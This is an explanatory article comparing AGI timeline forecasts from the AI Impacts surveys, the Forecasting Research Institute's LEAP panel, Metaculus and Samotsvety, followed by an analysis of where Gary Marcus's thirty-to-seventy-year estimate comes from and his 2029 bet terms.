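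Averaging the years themselves fails badly with these data because a few people typed enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The median of the years avoids this problem and gives the same curve as the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski prefers the median mainly for this convenience and says he has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

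Some forecasting researchers recommend combining estimates with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme answers more weight. If two people give 1% and 10%, their ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person gives 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, although that person now thinks the event is ten times less likely. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This is an improvement only if the person has good grounds for 0.1% and isn't just overconfident. The method doesn't work for the survey anyway, because many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such answer can force the combined estimate to 0% or 100%.

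Adamczewski could apply the rule only after replacing the most extreme answers with milder ones. To roughly match the ordinary mean, he had to raise every answer below 10% to 10% and lower every answer above 90% to 90%. So the published method in effect ignores how far beyond those limits people went. He finds that odd, because Grace's team had asked half of its respondents for the years when they thought the probability would reach 10% and 90%.

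In the actual survey, choosing the mean or the median changes the headline date less than the invented example suggests. For early years, most people give low chances and a few give high ones, so the mean is above the median. For late years, most people give high chances and a few still give very low ones, so the mean is below the median. The two curves must therefore cross, and for both HLMI and FAOL they cross near 50%. When Adamczewski kept the two questions separate, his preferred curves and rule gave even-chance years very similar to the published ones.

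Away from the middle, the rule matters a lot. His summary compares the published method with his own preferred version, which puts the HLMI and FAOL answers together:

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, Adamczewski's curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

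(For FAOL, Grace and colleagues published 2116, not 2110. The difference is trivial next to the others in the table.)

The year 2843 results from averaging sharply divided opinions, and no large group of researchers need have had the twenty-ninth century in mind. On FAOL, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The mean cannot reach 80% while a sizeable minority stays close to zero, and on the fitted curves some of that minority stays there for centuries. The median passes 80% once more than half of the respondents do, however low the rest remain. This is also why Adamczewski's combined forecast reaches 80% slightly before the HLMI forecast, even though it adds many later answers.

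### Should there be one date for tasks and jobs?

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from combining the two questions. Adamczewski argues that they are two wordings of one question and should have one answer. He also worries that people choose which one to report. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date. Seven articles are a small sample, but they fit the way people usually quote the survey, which is to give only 2047, the earlier of two dates with about equal standing.

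One objection to the 2073 date is that it represents neither group. It falls between two sets of answers that differ for unknown reasons, and its exact position depends on a weighting that Adamczewski chose. More people had answered the question about tasks, so he resampled the FAOL answers until both questions counted equally. If he had counted every respondent once, the date would have been earlier. If the FAOL answers reflect a misunderstanding about adoption, adding them makes the forecast worse.

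Adamczewski has a good reply to this sort of objection. Grace and colleagues already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ greatly for unknown reasons, and nobody insists on separate headline figures for those. One could say that researchers have no stable opinion on the date at all. Combining the answers is a reasonable way to summarise that uncertainty, as long as anyone who quotes 2073 also says that it combines two questions whose separate answers were about seventy years apart. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in the combination.

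He is much more certain that the survey's results should include the range of individual opinions. In his combined figures, a quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He would rather not publish an even-chance year at all. He suggests saying instead that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103, which is less quotable than a single date but much harder to mistake for a consensus.

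### Comparisons that hold up

Wording and format matter so much that comparing dates from different surveys is risky. The AI safety leaders' date was 2033, for example, while the AI Impacts date was 2042. The safety leaders gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, a format that produces earlier dates. In 2023, people who answered AI Impacts in that format expected HLMI seven years sooner than the combined figure. If the difference was similar in 2024, the comparable AI Impacts date would be around 2035 to 2037, and most of the apparent disagreement with the safety leaders would come from the form of the question. This is a rough calculation, and AGI and HLMI are still different targets.

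Comparisons within one survey are safer. Researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied in North America answered the same questions in the same formats, so an error that affects everyone equally will mostly cancel out in a comparison of the two groups' dates. The same applies to comparing answers to one question across successive years.

The fall in expected waiting times between 2022 and 2023 is unlikely to be due to chance. Grace and colleagues compared answers given in the fixed-probabilities format, using a test that gives little weight to extreme answers. If opinion had not changed, a difference at least as large as theirs would occur in about 1 in 10,000 surveys for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 5 in 1,000 for full automation of labor (FAOL). Even the format that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined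 in 2022.

The direction of that change is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain. AI Impacts describes a drop of one to five decades, depending on the question. There is also no clear trend before 2022. The HLMI date had barely moved since 2016, while the FAOL date had moved much later, so the choice of question determined whether the surveys showed stability or growing scepticism.

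From 2023 to 2024 both dates moved closer again, by five years for HLMI and 18 for FAOL. This reflects a change of opinion only if AI Impacts processed both rounds in the same way. It may not have, because Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his new code for later rounds, though that code can also apply the old method. The two methods gave very similar even-chance years for HLMI in 2023, so a switch between them is unlikely to explain the whole five years.

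## What do forecasting panels and forecasting sites say?

In spring 2026, a standing panel of AI experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Forecasters on Metaculus expect it much sooner. In late July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed median forecasts of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weakly general one.

Forecasting panels and sites question the same people repeatedly or let them revise their forecasts at any time. The organisers write down in advance what will settle each question, and they score the forecasts once the answer is known. AI Impacts instead draws a new sample for each survey, so it can rarely tell whether a particular researcher has changed their mind, and it pays everyone the same regardless of accuracy.

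Under a good scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecaster by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Saying 100% instead would raise it to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

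All this helps a lot with questions about next year. How much it helps forecast AGI depends on whether people who forecast next year well also forecast 2050 well, which nobody can check yet.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. About once a month, members answer five or six questions and explain their reasoning. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who had completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

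Each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the expert result, so people who study or build AI systems account for only about half of it. This seems to matter little, because Murphy and colleagues found that the groups' forecasts were similar and rarely differed by a statistically significant amount.

The panel also had a low response rate. The institute listed 4,013 people across the four groups, and 280 of them (about 7%) completed a survey. (Others joined by different routes, such as a recommendation from someone the institute had invited.) People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded, while the share of employees of the top AI companies fell from 18% to 8%.

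Unlike AI Impacts, the institute corrects for such imbalances. It uses raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts respondents' weights, one characteristic at a time, until the weighted sample resembles the invited group. This roughly halves the weight of a respondent with ties to effective altruism. The correction barely changed the main results of the first three surveys, which is decent evidence that neither imbalance distorts the panel much. Raking can't correct for traits that the institute didn't measure, such as not taking the subject seriously.

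Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The institute found the superforecasters through Good Judgment, a company that keeps a list of them. Most had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence services. They spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public, although the experts are paid twice as much as the superforecasters.

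In the first three surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected less than either group on most questions. In spring 2026, however, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

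It is hard to write forecasting questions that can be clearly settled. Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Even a clear question can have a surprising answer. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A forecaster who had expected governments to step in would have been broadly right but received no credit.

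The panel's first general question about AI progress had a more serious problem. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, describe progress as slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid anyway, should answer 20%. So should a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that every panellist would call it rapid. The 23% figure is therefore poor evidence of what experts expect. A writer called titotal explained the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Forecasting Research Institute then revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

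### The panel's dates for AGI

The institute asked the panel its AGI question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question avoids the most serious part of titotal's objection, because whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists has a yes or no answer.

Superforecasters gave almost the same answers as the experts. The median probability was 80% in both groups, and the conditional median was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. That three-year difference is small compared with the spread of the experts' forecast, whose middle half runs from 2039 to 2065. The institute's summary gives no quartiles for superforecasters.

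The panel as a whole is even more uncertain than that range suggests, because the range reflects a typical expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement between experts. On the questions in the first three surveys where Murphy and colleagues could separate the two, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variance and each expert's own uncertainty for 49%. If the AGI question is similar, the standard deviation for the whole panel would be about 1.4 times that for a typical expert.

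A conditional median can also become earlier when a forecaster grows less confident that AGI will ever arrive. Suppose a forecaster starts with the beliefs in the first row below, then decides that if AGI has not arrived by 2050, it probably needs something nobody will find.

| | Chance by 2050 | Chance from 2051 to 2099 | Chance of neither | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
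| Before | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| After | 40% | 10% | 50% | 80% |

Her conditional median has moved from 2050 to well before it, because 80% of her remaining probability for this century falls by 2050. She now thinks AGI is much less likely to arrive this century, and no more likely to arrive by any particular date. If the panel's next AGI date is earlier than 2050, readers should check whether its 80% probability of AGI this century has changed before concluding that experts expect AGI sooner. The institute publishes both numbers, but newspapers may print only the year.

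The remaining 20% also combines worlds where AGI comes after 2100, worlds where it never comes, and worlds where it exists but half the panel doesn't accept that it does.

Despite its title, the institute's post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives no earlier AGI date from the panel. It instead compares forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040. Forecasters answered on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium such as agriculture. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

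The institute also matched people's old and new answers to see how individual forecasts, not just the averages, had changed. Of the participants who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point, and 74% stayed within a point. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeated questioning of this kind may help separate real changes of mind from noise, and may show which experts respond best to new evidence. When the institute repeats the AGI question, it will be able to compare individual answers about AGI dates in the same way.

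The next two surveys, which ran until 7 July 2026, covered AI's harms and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's summaries (the second is *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*) contain no newer AGI date.

### Metaculus

Anyone can open a Metaculus account and forecast. On a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve, and the site combines the users' latest curves, giving more weight to recent ones. The published date is the median of the combined curve. Metaculus doesn't select the forecasters or correct for who they are, so the forecast reflects the views of people who like forecasting and are interested in AI.

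The tests for the first general AI system are much harder than the four for the weakly general one, though at least some humans must be able to complete each of them, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*. A single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation that includes images and audio files, with judges who are trying to expose it. The same system must also answer exam questions in a wide range of academic subjects, solve programming problems like those companies set in job interviews, and, when connected to suitable robot hardware, assemble a detailed model car from the instructions.

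The easier question appeared on Metaculus in January 2020, and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) followed that August. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises other sources, reports that the Metaculus median for AGI was then 50 years away, or about 2070. This figure is second-hand, and the site doesn't specify which question it comes from, but the median has since moved more than three decades earlier, which is too much for those uncertainties to explain. All of that shift had happened by early 2025, and the dates have mostly moved later since. The table gives medians, with the middle half of the forecast in brackets where a saved copy shows it.

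| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | – |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
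| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Some of this movement could come from new forecasters. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* notes that a group's forecast can change just because its membership has changed. The number of people forecasting the harder question on Metaculus rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 in August, and the median date moved more than two years later over the same period. But new forecasters probably don't explain all of the movement. In 2025, only one of the well-known individuals tracked in the same post, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone it tracks who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The harder question roughly follows this pattern, since its date had moved from June 2033 back to September 2032 by the time Longterm Wiki saved a copy in March 2026.

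The forecast date for the easier question kept moving later, from May 2027 as of July 2025 to August 2028 as of July 2026, while AI systems improved a great deal. There is no known explanation from the forecasters themselves. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" for a question, but these are little help. One factor, listed under Anthony (2020) in October 2025, was the confirmation of long contracts for computing power. It was labelled as pointing to a later date, which seems backwards, and nobody had voted for it.

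The passage of time alone can explain the delay. In July 2025, forecasters on Anthony's question gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. If they kept these beliefs and 2025 ended without such a system, the new median would be the date that splits the remaining 75% in half, which is where the old curve reached 62.5%. A straight line between the old 50% and 75% dates puts that at about November 2028, eighteen months later than the old median. The July 2026 median was earlier than that, even though seven more months had passed, so forecasters had, if anything, become slightly more optimistic about the remaining years.

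The tests are another likely cause. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that by February 2026 AI had met every condition except the Atari game. His examples were three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, whereas the question requires a single system to pass every test. A newer model could presumably pass those three tests, but someone still has to run the tests on one system, get it to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, and show that it trained on fewer than ten of the relevant mathematics exams. AI companies have little reason to do this. The August 2028 date is probably in part a forecast of when someone will run and document these tests, so it is a weak guide to when AI will be generally capable.

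The harder Metaculus question is more informative, but it too depends heavily on one test, the model car. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which has shown an expected date in 2036. That date is a mean, so it should be later than a median, and it is roughly consistent with the Metaculus forecast.

### Samotsvety

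Eight members of Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave AGI forecasts in January 2023, before the release of GPT-4. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass for a well-informed human with access to experts, even when questioned by judges trying to unmask it. On average, the forecasters put the probability of AGI at 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The year by which each forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was, on average, 2041.

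With only eight forecasters, one answer can noticeably change the average. The years they gave for a 50% chance of AGI ranged from 2034 to 2060, and six of the eight were 2039 or earlier. Without the 2060 answer, the average would have been 2039. Two forecasters gave no year for a 90% chance because they thought a catastrophe might well prevent AGI from ever arriving, so the published average for that year, 2164, leaves out two of the more pessimistic answers.

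The group had also raised its estimate quickly. Its previous forecast gave only a 32% chance over the twenty years to late 2042. Samotsvety attributes the change to more thought, hands-on use of the latest AI systems, and a shift in method. Some members still gave weight to simple rules that estimate the chance of a breakthrough from how long people have tried without success, but the group now relied more on imagining progress year by year. Both approaches are defensible, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't show which one works for AGI. The choice seems to have mattered a lot here.

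### Scores for questions that may stay open for decades

Samotsvety says its record comes mostly from questions that resolve within twelve months. The superforecasters on LEAP earned that title largely on similar short-term questions, and 80,000 Hours warns that skill at forecasting near-term events may not carry over to radically new events in the distant future. It is still reasonable to prefer people who have been right about something to people who have never tracked their accuracy. Forecasters with a track record tend to know what a 70% probability means and to notice when a question's wording matters. These habits are useful in general, but they don't amount to knowledge of when AGI will arrive.

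Murphy and colleagues are asking the same people short-term and long-term questions about AI, and plan to check whether those who do well on the short-term questions hold distinctive views about the long term. A first hint comes from members of the public who had earlier accuracy scores. The less accurate forecasters expected faster progress in areas such as drug discovery and self-driving taxis, while the more accurate ones expected more investment in AI and more use of AI companions. All the correlations were weak. The largest was 0.27, so past accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation in answers to any question. Among the public, at least, more accurate forecasters do not clearly expect faster or slower progress than others.

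Experts on the panel have little financial reason to be careful about AGI dates. They earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part and may win prizes for accuracy, but a forecast about 2050 can't be scored for accuracy in 2026. The institute has committed to three years of surveys, which doesn't guarantee that a panel will still exist to vote in 2050. The other incentives to be careful are a prize for well-argued explanations, reputation and conscience.

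For questions that will not be resolved soon, the institute is considering another kind of reward, which scores each forecaster against the other forecasters' answers. This can work well if the best way to predict careful colleagues is to think carefully oneself. It can also penalize someone who has seen something the others missed, and that person's answer may be the most useful one on AGI. Murphy and colleagues had not used the method in the first three surveys and had not yet chosen a version of it.

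Metaculus gives its users an incentive to forecast early dates. A user who expects AGI in 2080 will probably never see the question resolve, so anyone who cared only about the points they would live to collect would ignore late scenarios and forecast as if AGI were certain to come soon. Most users evidently don't do this, because in October 2025 their combined forecast for the first general AI system still gave a 25% chance of a date after June 2045. However, in August 2025 the forecast gave only a 1.4% chance of a date after the end of 2199, when the question closes. A user who thinks AGI will never come would have to wait until then to be proved right.

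## Where does Gary Marcus's range of thirty to seventy years come from, and what does it rest on?

The range of thirty to seventy years that people attribute to Gary Marcus can't be traced to a first-hand source. The closest match is a conversation he published in early 2023, in which he expected AGI "quite possibly before the end of this century" and imagined a route to it that would take seventy years. Counted from 2023, the range runs from 2053 to 2093. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks have basic flaws, and those arguments support the claim that AGI isn't close. But the number of years rests on a much weaker guess about how many discoveries are missing and how often people will make them.

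Marcus is a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. He first studied how children learn language and later founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He is now best known for arguing that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not lead to AGI by themselves.

### The dates he has given

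In his 2023 conversation with Grady Booch, a software designer and IBM Fellow, Marcus was the more optimistic about when AGI would arrive. Booch agreed with him about the faults of LLMs but did not expect AGI in their lifetimes. The published text has no date, but Marcus treats 2023 as the current year and says he introduced a debate on AGI "just the other day". His slides for a later talk, *AI isn’t over yet nor yet in the right place*, date that debate to 23 December 2022.

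The phrase "thirty to seventy years" does not appear in the conversation, but it could easily be someone's summary of it. Booch describes Marcus's view as AGI "within a few decades". Marcus says that if AGI needed a new type of chip, inventing one might take thirty years. He also says that if seven discoveries are missing and researchers make one per decade, AGI will still arrive within 75 years. This explanation is a guess, and a different interview may contain the exact words.

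Marcus had given an explicit range five years earlier in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers (Ford, 2018). He said AGI might come in 2030 with phenomenal luck, more likely in 2050, and in the worst case in 2130. He wanted to give a confidence interval rather than a single date, but he attached no probabilities to it. He was vaguer in 2019, when he was asked about the distant future of AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Gary Marcus* and said that 500 years was probably plenty of time to get there.

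Marcus seems to have given his latest estimate in an episode of the podcast Keen On America, released after his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. According to the host's summary, he thinks AGI will not arrive in 2027, and perhaps not even by 2050, but is confident that it will arrive by 2100.

| When | What Marcus expected | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2030 if very lucky, more likely 2050, at worst 2130 | 12, 32 and 112 |
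| 2019 | Probably within 500 years | Up to 500 |
| Early 2023 | Quite possibly before the end of the century | Up to about 77 |
| 2024 or later | Perhaps not by 2050, but by 2100 | Up to about 75 |

A range of thirty to seventy years fits the last two rows fairly well. It fits the 2018 answer less well because it leaves out both the lucky case and the worst case. The range is best read as a paraphrase of his view around 2023, with the years counted from then.

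These dates are less extreme than Marcus's reputation suggests. His "more likely" date in 2018 was 2050, eleven years earlier than the 2061 date AI researchers gave in the 2016 AI Impacts survey for HLMI, a harder target. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also had a conditional median of 2050 in spring 2026. Marcus has become an outlier mainly because other people moved their dates earlier and he did not. He may even have moved his a little later, but his statements take such different forms that it's hard to be sure.

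### Why he thinks neural networks are not enough

Marcus's doubts go back to experiments he did in the 1990s on small neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical connections until their outputs match a set of examples. He gave the networks a very simple task, to return whatever binary number they received, and trained them only on numbers that ended in the same digit. The networks learned these examples and handled most new numbers with the same ending, but they failed on numbers with the other ending. Marcus describes the experiment in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, a conversation with the physicist Brian Greene.

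If every training example ends in 1, a network can get a perfect score by always producing a final 1. Nothing in its training shows that it should copy the last digit as it does the others. A person would notice that the answer always matches the question and would apply that rule to any number. Researchers call the network's error a failure to generalise out of distribution, meaning beyond the kinds of example in its training data.

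Babies seem to do better. In a 1999 experiment that Marcus described to Ford, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to invented sentences such as "ga na na", in which the second syllable repeats. They then looked longer when they heard a sentence with a different pattern ("wo fe wo") than when they heard one with the same pattern ("wo fe fe"). Both sentences used new syllables, so the babies must have learned something about the pattern.

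Marcus also thinks that neural networks lack stable models of the world. His favourite example is a system that the AI company DeepMind trained to play the Atari game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down a wall. The system seemed to have learned to tunnel through the wall and trap the ball behind it, but moving the paddle up three pixels made it fail. Marcus concluded that it had memorised which moves worked on particular arrangements of pixels, without forming any concept of a wall or a paddle.

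People's models of the world include many facts that hardly anyone writes down. For example, people know that toasters are smaller than cars without having to read it, so they would find it odd to hear that a toaster ran someone over. Marcus argues that a system without such knowledge can't reliably work out what a speaker has left unsaid, so its reasoning fails in ways that a person's would not.

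Failures like these matter most when errors have serious consequences. Marcus told Ford that a self-driving car might reach 99.99% accuracy in Manhattan and still be far worse than a human driver. If a car had to make one important judgement every second, 99.99% accuracy would mean a mistake about every three hours.

Marcus argues that more data won't fully solve the problem, because data pile up fastest for ordinary situations, while the trouble comes from a long tail of unusual ones. Each is rare, but there are so many kinds that a driver is always likely to meet one. A larger training set covers more of the tail but never all of it. He also distrusts charts of steady improvement, and told Greene about a father who joked that his baby had doubled in weight in a month and so would weigh a trillion pounds by college.

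The joke is a fair warning against extending any curve forever, but it doesn't help predict when a particular curve will flatten. The long-tail argument is also incomplete, because a system can match people without handling every conceivable situation, since people also make mistakes when something unexpected happens. It only has to fail about as rarely as they do, and more data and computing power might achieve that without any new principle. Small networks from the 1990s are limited evidence about this, because modern systems train on so much text that far fewer situations are entirely new to them. Marcus says the same weakness has appeared repeatedly over the past thirty years. About three quarters of respondents to the 2025 AAAI survey doubted scaling, as he does.

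### What he thinks is missing

Marcus wants to keep neural networks but combine them with explicit symbols and rules of the kind ordinary computer programs use, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. A program with the instruction "output = input" copies every number correctly, including ones it has never processed before, but a neural network is much better at recognising a face or a handwritten digit. A combined system might have both strengths.

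His favourite model for this is again children's language. A child who has never heard the past tense of "rouge" can still say that somebody "rouged" her face, by applying the rule "add -ed". Children seem to produce irregular forms such as "sang" from memory and by similarity to words like "rang". Marcus and his doctoral supervisor, Steven Pinker, proposed that children use both a rule and something like a neural network.

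Building rules into machines is an old idea with a mixed record. Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, began around 1984 and by most accounts did not work very well, as Marcus acknowledges. He told the magazine Communications of the ACM that combining the two approaches would not be enough to produce systems that can observe something and work out how it functions, and might only get researchers "part of the way there". According to the Keen On America summary, the technology that leads to AGI probably hasn't been invented yet.

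In 2019 the host of Voices in AI asked Marcus whether people could build a general intelligence, even over centuries, and he said they absolutely could. He thought researchers were working on the wrong things because big data attracted the money, and he agreed with the host that fewer than a dozen groups were working on general intelligence.

### Where the number comes from

The arguments so far support the claim that AGI won't arrive soon or through these methods alone, but they would support it equally well if AGI were fifteen years away or 150. To reach a range of thirty to seventy years, Marcus needs to know how many discoveries are missing and how long each will take, and he told Booch that nobody knows either of these things.

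Marcus's only calculation assumes seven discoveries at one per decade, which gives seventy years. He didn't estimate that seven were needed. He was trying to show that AGI would arrive this century even if a lot remained to be done, so he chose figures that he thought represented slow progress. Reading the seventy years as his prediction makes his argument seem pessimistic, when he meant it as a reason for optimism.

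The result also depends on whether the discoveries have to come one after another. Suppose that researchers work on all seven problems at once, that each has the same constant chance of being solved in any year, and that each takes ten years on average. The average wait for the first solution is then 10/7 years, for the next one 10/6, and so on, which gives a total of

10 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 26 years.

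| Invented assumption | Average wait | Date, counted from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven discoveries in sequence, ten years each | 70 years | 2093 |
| Three discoveries in sequence, ten years each | 30 years | 2053 |
| Seven discoveries in parallel, ten years each | 26 years | 2049 |

The same seven discoveries can give roughly either end of the range, depending on how researchers organise the work. The answer is probably in between, because some problems can be solved separately while others depend on earlier answers. Booch and Marcus both consider fitting the parts together a huge problem in itself, and this work presumably has to come late.

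Chance makes the date even less certain. If the seven discoveries come in sequence at random times, averaging one per decade, the middle 80% of possible waits for all seven runs from about 39 to 105 years. The chance that all seven arrive by the end of 2100 is about two in three. That fits Marcus's "quite possibly" fairly well, though there is no sign that he reasoned this way.

Marcus offers some evidence about the speed of discovery, mostly from biology. In 1944 Oswald Avery identified DNA as the material of heredity. Nine years later Watson and Crick worked out its structure with help from Rosalind Franklin's data, and by 1983 Kary Mullis had found a way to copy DNA in the laboratory. Marcus calls this an astonishing amount of progress in just under forty years. He also notes that new ideas in computing spread even faster. Researchers invented the transformer, the type of network behind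 LLMs, in 2017, and it was widely used by 2023.

These cases show how fast a field can move once it has the right idea, but they are little help in estimating how long it will take to find that idea. Marcus points out that biologists had long believed, wrongly, that genes were made of proteins. Common sense is a worse example from his own field. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was worrying about it in 1959, and in 2023 Marcus still saw no solution he could take very seriously. If common sense is one of the seven discoveries, a decade for each looks fast.

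### Booch's longer wait

Booch thought AGI was "a few generations" away, and he gave no probabilities either. Three generations of 25 to 30 years would be 75 to 90 years, so the low end of his estimate is roughly the high end of the range attributed to Marcus.

His main reason is that nobody knows how to assemble the parts of a mind into a whole, which he calls a problem of architecture. He has studied many designs that their inventors thought would lead to AGI, and built one himself. In his experience, researchers discover with each step forward that they need something else. He also objects to Marcus's remark that AGI is now mostly a matter of software. Large software projects often go badly even when everyone understands the goal, as with the US tax authority's ageing computer systems.

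The time needed to put scientific discoveries together is a good reason to add time to any estimate that counts only the discoveries. Marcus's seven-decade calculation includes no separate time for this step.

Booch's appeals to biology are less convincing. He points out that scientists have mapped a worm's entire nervous system without being able to build an artificial one, and that evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to human minds. But engineers don't have to copy a brain to build something intelligent. When the host of Voices in AI brought up the same worm example, Marcus replied that a map of the brain's connections would not help AI much any time soon, and that studying how people reason was more promising. The pace of evolution is also a poor guide to how long AI will take. Marcus told Ford that evolution spent its first 900 million years mostly on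 bacteria and sped up once it had useful parts to build on.

Booch and Marcus also had different targets. Booch disliked the term AGI and preferred to talk about a synthetic mind, which he said would need self-awareness and some form of subjective experience. Marcus required only that a machine be as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person, whether or not it felt anything. Machines could therefore meet Marcus's standard decades before they met Booch's. The two men agreed that the loser would buy a pizza, though neither is likely to be alive when the bet can be settled.

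### The bets

Marcus has been much more precise about what AI will not do by a particular year. In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not arrive by then. Within about a week, other people had joined Marcus's side and raised the stake to $500,000. Musk had not replied by early 2023.

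The letter lists five things that Marcus predicted AI would be unable to do in 2029. He would lose if AI managed at least three of them. In June 2024 he clarified that a single system had to do all three. Musk never took the bet, so it has no appointed judge, and the right-hand column below is only an informal assessment as of October 2026.

| Task | How close is AI? |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and what is happening | Models can take in video and describe a plot, but Marcus set no error rate |
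| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, including about things the text only implies | Models can read whole novels, so the dispute is about "reliably" |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | Probably the furthest away, because robotics lags behind other AI |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Models can write programs of this length, but even good human teams rarely produce bug-free code |
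| Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Systems can do this for some published proofs, but not yet for any proof one might pick |

Only the cooking task needs a body, so a system without one could still win the bet. The outcome will probably depend on how strictly a judge reads words such as "reliably", "bug-free" and "arbitrary" (Marcus's word for the kitchens and the proofs). Most people would fail the tasks if these words were read literally, but AI could plausibly pass by 2029 if the judge took them to mean "about as well as a competent professional".

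Marcus proposed these tests as a practical version of his definition of AGI, and AI has made visible progress on at least four of them in four years, which is awkward for his longer range. If one system passes three by 2029, AGI will have arrived, by his own rule, more than twenty years before 2053. He could fairly say that the tests turned out to be easier than general intelligence, as he did about *Jeopardy!*. IBM's Watson surprised him by winning that quiz in 2011, but he later concluded that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia pages, so the computer had mostly needed to find the right page. But if he explains away too many passed tests like this, nothing could refute his forecast.

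We would learn less from a win for Marcus than from a loss. If AI fails the tests in 2029, that will count against Musk, but it will be equally compatible with AGI arriving in 2032 and in 2090.

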